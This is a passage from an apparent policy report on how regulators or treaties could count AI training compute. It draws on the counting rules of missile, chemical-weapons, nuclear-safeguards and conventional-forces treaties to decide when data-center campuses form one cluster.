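Aggregation creates work for organizations far below the threshold, because a regulator needs their reports to add up the compute. The burden depends heavily on the amount of compute at which reporting starts. Baker and colleagues concentrate on the use of thousands of chips for months, which leaves out most universities and small companies. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would include many of them. Its drafters accept that burden because they want to prevent nearly all large-scale training. A government that only wants safety reports from leading developers could set a much higher starting point and let companies use estimates, as the Commission does.

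A broad key can also join companies that have little to do with each other. Two rivals may rent from the same cloud or share an investor, and a university may contribute a few machines to a project it doesn't direct. Requiring control rather than any financial connection would exclude most ordinary investors. Companies also need a way to challenge a mistake. Under the AI Act, a provider that disputes its model's classification can see the file and respond before the Commission rejects its arguments. Its duties continue in the meantime, so it can't use a weak challenge to gain time. Waiting for a decision is tolerable when the duty is to file reports but could be very expensive under a ban on training.

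The same records would be valuable to spies and competitors because they could reveal where a company's chips are, how much computing power it has and when it is training a new model. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but requires them to describe and justify the omissions and keep the originals for five years. The draft treaty would let officials review training code and data at the facility but forbid inspectors to take data away.

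A central registry would need stricter protection than either of these, since it would combine many companies' secrets in one place. The regulator could keep customer names separate from chip records and join them only when a total approached a threshold. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a treaty between rivals, each side might refuse to give the other a complete list of its chips and their locations. The two governments could then exchange totals and commit to the detailed records with hashes, opening only the entries that inspectors selected. Most of the records would stay secret, but each side would still have to test whether the other's list was complete.

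## What do arms-control counting rules show about defining a unit?

The United States negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union and later Russia, although neither side could fully check the other's totals and neither wanted the other's inspectors to look inside every missile. The negotiators had to define one unit, choose a visible object to represent it, and agree on how much error to accept. Treaties on chemicals, nuclear material and tanks also had to define places, which is closer to deciding whether two campuses are one cluster.

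### Missiles that count by type

SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty from 1979, limited heavy bombers and missile launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes. It set lower limits for launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, including 820 for those on land. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it, so the treaty counted launchers by type. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project), once a country had tested a launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. The Soviet RS-18 missile had flown both with one warhead and with several, so every RS-18 counted as a multiple-warhead missile.

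At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked much like the silos that held multiple-warhead ones. So the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a broader rule, which counted every launcher in both fields as a multiple-warhead launcher.

Under SALT II, an aircraft of a bomber type could usually stay out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning differences that satellites could see and that showed the aircraft couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and promised to alter all of them within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, though the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits for several years.

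### One force, two totals

START I, from 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers, but the two sides didn't directly count most of the warheads. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* attributed a number of warheads to each missile type, which the parties multiplied by the number of deployed missiles. For a new type, the attributed number was normally the largest number of warheads in any flight test. Release maneuvers counted even if the missile released nothing, so one that released three warheads and made the maneuvers for five more counted as having eight.

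For some new missile types, a formula based on weight set a minimum warhead count. The parties took 40% of the missile's maximum payload, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, and rounded down. A missile with a payload of 2,500 kg and 150 kg warheads would count as having at least six warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only two.

A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to some missile types, but it had to make the change hard to reverse. If it removed more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads. Land-based missiles of the same type could not share a base if they had different attributed numbers.

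New START (2010) relied more on actual loads. Under the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried, while each heavy bomber counted as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the bomber figure was arbitrary. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count.

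The table applies both treaties' counting rules to part of the US force listed in the U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* for January 2009. Its figures are based on an assumed four warheads per Trident II missile, half the number attributed to it.

| Part of the force | Warheads under START I | Warheads under New START |
|---|---|---|
| 336 Trident II missiles | 2,688 | 1,344 |
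| 96 launch tubes on four converted submarines | 576 | 0 |
| 94 B-52 bombers equipped for nuclear cruise missiles | 940 | 94 |
| Total | 4,204 | 1,438 |

START I's rules give a warhead count nearly three times as high as New START's for the same force. The converted submarines no longer carried ballistic missiles, but they still counted under START I because the United States had not cut out their missile compartments. Both treaties undercount what the bombers could carry. With up to 20 cruise missiles each, the 94 bombers could carry 1,880.

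The official US total also fell, from 5,576 warheads under START I's rules in January 2009 to 1,800 under New START's in February 2011, while Russia's fell from 3,909 to 1,537. Some of that drop came from real reductions, but much of it came from the new counting rules. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not reduce the number of deployed warheads at all.

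Counting the warheads actually on missiles required more inspection. The inspected country first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year, and the inspected country could cover the warheads as long as their number remained clear. If one missile in 20 had an extra warhead, ten random choices would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such missile. In the gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues for data centers, the prover similarly commits to its data before it learns which records the verifier will check.

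This approach works only with continued access. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing treaty data, and the United States then withheld its own. From then on, each side had to rely on its own intelligence, and could still use satellites to count silos but not the warheads inside them.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, so its counting rules are a precedent rather than a working system. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States had not responded to Russia's offer to keep to the main limits informally. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that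 they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations were under way in December.

### Rules that define places

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian industry, where the same equipment can make a pesticide or an ingredient for a weapon. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three nested levels of a facility. A unit is the set of equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained area or building with one or more units. A plant site is the "local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control, including shared offices, utilities and waste treatment.

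Some thresholds apply to the whole site and others to each plant. For most ordinary organic chemicals, a country must declare a site if all its plants together made more than 200 tonnes in the previous year. Three plants making 80 tonnes each would exceed that threshold if they counted as one site, but not if they counted as three. For organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the country must also declare the site if any one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical. Three plants making 25 tonnes each would stay below that threshold, even on the same site.

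The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses four overlapping terms:

- A facility is a reactor or other listed type of plant, or any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.
- A location outside facilities customarily uses one effective kilogram or less.
- A material balance area is any area where inspectors can establish the stock and measure everything that enters or leaves.
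- A site is the area that a country marks out around a facility or location, including nearby buildings that provide essential services.

An effective kilogram adjusts for how useful nuclear material would be in a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is 25 kg at 20% enrichment but 625 kg at 4%. H100-equivalents similarly put different AI chips on one scale, though they measure computing speed rather than danger.

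Nuclear material split among small locations stays under IAEA oversight, because a location below the threshold still has duties, though lighter ones. A country can ask the agency to exempt small quantities altogether, but the agency caps the total it can exempt across the country. A compute rule could likewise exempt small groups of chips while limiting how many exempt chips one owner may hold.

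The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment. Its "object of verification" was usually a military unit, such as a regiment, that held some of this equipment, though storage sites and some other facilities also qualified. One base could contain several objects. Inspectors named the object they wanted to see and could also visit the rest of the base, except for areas that belonged exclusively to another object. A country with more objects had to accept more inspections, so it could have reduced the number by merging objects. Russia left the treaty in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation.

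### The rules applied to two campuses

None of these rules was written for computers, but each suggests a way to treat the two example campuses.

| Borrowed rule | What a verifier would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II's type rule | Every campus whose design has supported joint training | One cluster, even after the second campus switches to chatbots |
| START I's attribution | A fixed number of chips per rack and the full rated speed of each outside port | One cluster if the ports could carry the gradients |
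| New START's actual loads | Chips declared as part of the joint run, with random checks | One cluster during joint training, two at other times |
| Chemical plant sites | Each campus, plus a national total | Two sites |
| IAEA material balance areas | Chips entering, leaving and present at each campus | Two accounts that have to agree about transfers |
| Objects of verification | Each operator's or customer's chips at each campus | Two objects if one company uses both campuses, more if they have many customers |

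The first three rows show the choice between counting what machines could do and counting what they are doing. At full capacity, the two campuses together exceed the hypothetical threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Under the type rule, they would stay above it whatever the second campus was doing. Under a rule based on actual use, the operator could drop below the threshold by ending the joint run, but the verifier would then have to detect any restart.

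A capability rule needs a fair way to exempt campuses that don't train together. As with the Soviet tankers, a campus that serves a chatbot is the same machine as one used for training, but it does a different job. An operator could try to prove the difference by physically limiting the campus's outside connection. This would prevent ordinary synchronous training with other campuses, but low-communication methods can need less outgoing bandwidth than serving the chatbot does. If those methods work at this scale, outgoing bandwidth can't serve as a functionally related difference.

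Inspectors also need something to count. They could count the 7,500 servers at each campus and multiply by eight chips per server, just as the parties to the missile treaties multiplied missiles by the number of warheads attributed to each. This would include broken chips and empty slots. START I overcounted in a similar way, because an empty silo still counted as if it held a missile. The United States had 100 such silos, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an overcount can be tolerable because everyone knows that the error makes the total too high, and the operator can correct it by removing the equipment under agreed procedures.

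Undercounts need more care because they give operators a reason to rearrange their machines. START I counted a US bomber with cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A compute rule could similarly discount chips at a distant campus because they are harder to use with the rest. With a discount of one half, the example pair would have 5.9 × 10^19 + 3.0 × 10^19 = 8.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the 10^20 threshold. The pair would reach the threshold only if the second campus counted at 68% or more. The negotiated discount would then determine whether the rule applied, and operators would benefit from putting their chips wherever the discount was largest.

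If units are nested, no single boundary has to serve every purpose. Chips could be proved genuine at the server level and counted at the building level, while inspections and cable monitoring could cover the whole campus. The chemical treaty's definition of a plant site would suit the campus level well, because it includes shared infrastructure but covers only locally integrated plants. It would not join campuses 1,100 km apart, so a rule about training would also need a total across campuses. The treaty has national totals for some chemicals, but a national total for AI would also include every unrelated AI company in the country.

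Material balance areas are a suitable unit for tracking the chips themselves. If the first campus begins a month with 60,000 H100s, receives 500 and ships 300, it should have 60,200. If inspectors find only 60,150, the operator has to explain where the other 50 went. Any chips shipped to the second campus should also appear in that campus's account. The draft AI treaty's chip register, with notice before transfers, would support this bookkeeping.

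The method doesn't work for gradients, because a campus that sends a gradient to another campus keeps its own copy. It could send the same data to a third campus without creating the kind of shortage that appears when a kilogram of plutonium leaves an area. A ledger of chips could show that the third campus existed, but not that it had joined the run.

### Where the comparison fails

A silo takes months to build or convert, and the work is visible to satellites. Under START I, a new silo counted as holding a missile once the concrete was in place or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. A cluster's network partitions can change in about a minute, and an optical switch can send light to a different building without anyone moving a cable. A count of current connections would therefore be much less stable than a count of silos.

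One response, based on START I's rules for lowering warhead numbers, is to give credit only for physical changes that take time to undo. An operator who wanted the two campuses to count separately might have to remove the long-distance transceivers and disconnect the fiber, rather than change a setting. A rule like the one against mixing missiles with different attributed warhead numbers at one base could require a campus to keep all its racks in the same category, so that inspectors would not have to trust the software that separated them. Both measures would be costly for cloud companies, which depend on being able to move machines between customers.

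Type rules also relied on tests that the other side could watch. Long-range missiles are hard to test in secret, and START I required the parties to transmit their missiles' test data in readable form. Researchers, however, can test a new training method indoors on a handful of GPUs. The original DiLoCo tests used only eight workers. A verifier might therefore learn that a campus design can support joint training long after its operator does.

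Weight limited missiles more firmly than bandwidth limits clusters. START I's 40% formula worked because a missile can lift only a limited weight and every warhead has some minimum weight. For clusters, the equivalent of the lightest warhead would be the smallest data exchange that still lets two sites train one model. Low-communication methods have already made that exchange far smaller, so if a rule attributes a number to a link based on one training method, that number could soon be far too low.

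The quantities are also very different. Russia had 814 deployed missiles and bombers under START I's rules in 2009, while the two example campuses have 120,000 chips. The difference matters less for random sampling, which depends mainly on the share of items that break the rule. But chips fail often and companies replace them every few years, so chip records would contain far more ordinary errors. Inspectors would also have to enter private facilities full of trade secrets. For these problems, the chemical treaty and the IAEA's safeguards are better models than the missile treaties.

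In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker was cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable challenges of checking AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had managed. That preparation included secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without revealing private information. Baker's conclusion is about verifying compliance in general and doesn't settle which groups of chips a treaty should treat as one unit.

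Renting is the hardest difference to accommodate. The missile treaties could assume that one government owned a weapon, operated it and decided how to use it. New START also barred both countries from transferring the weapons it covered to anyone else or basing them abroad. With rented compute, one company may own the chips, a second may run the building, and a customer in another country may decide what the chips do. The chemical treaty's "one operational control" would be ambiguous in this case, because the cloud company controls the power and network while the customer controls the training run. The European treaty's objects of verification fit better, since several can share a base and inspectors can visit one without searching the others. But a customer can give up 12,000 GPUs on Friday and rent 12,000 others from a competitor on Monday, whereas a regiment normally keeps its tanks.
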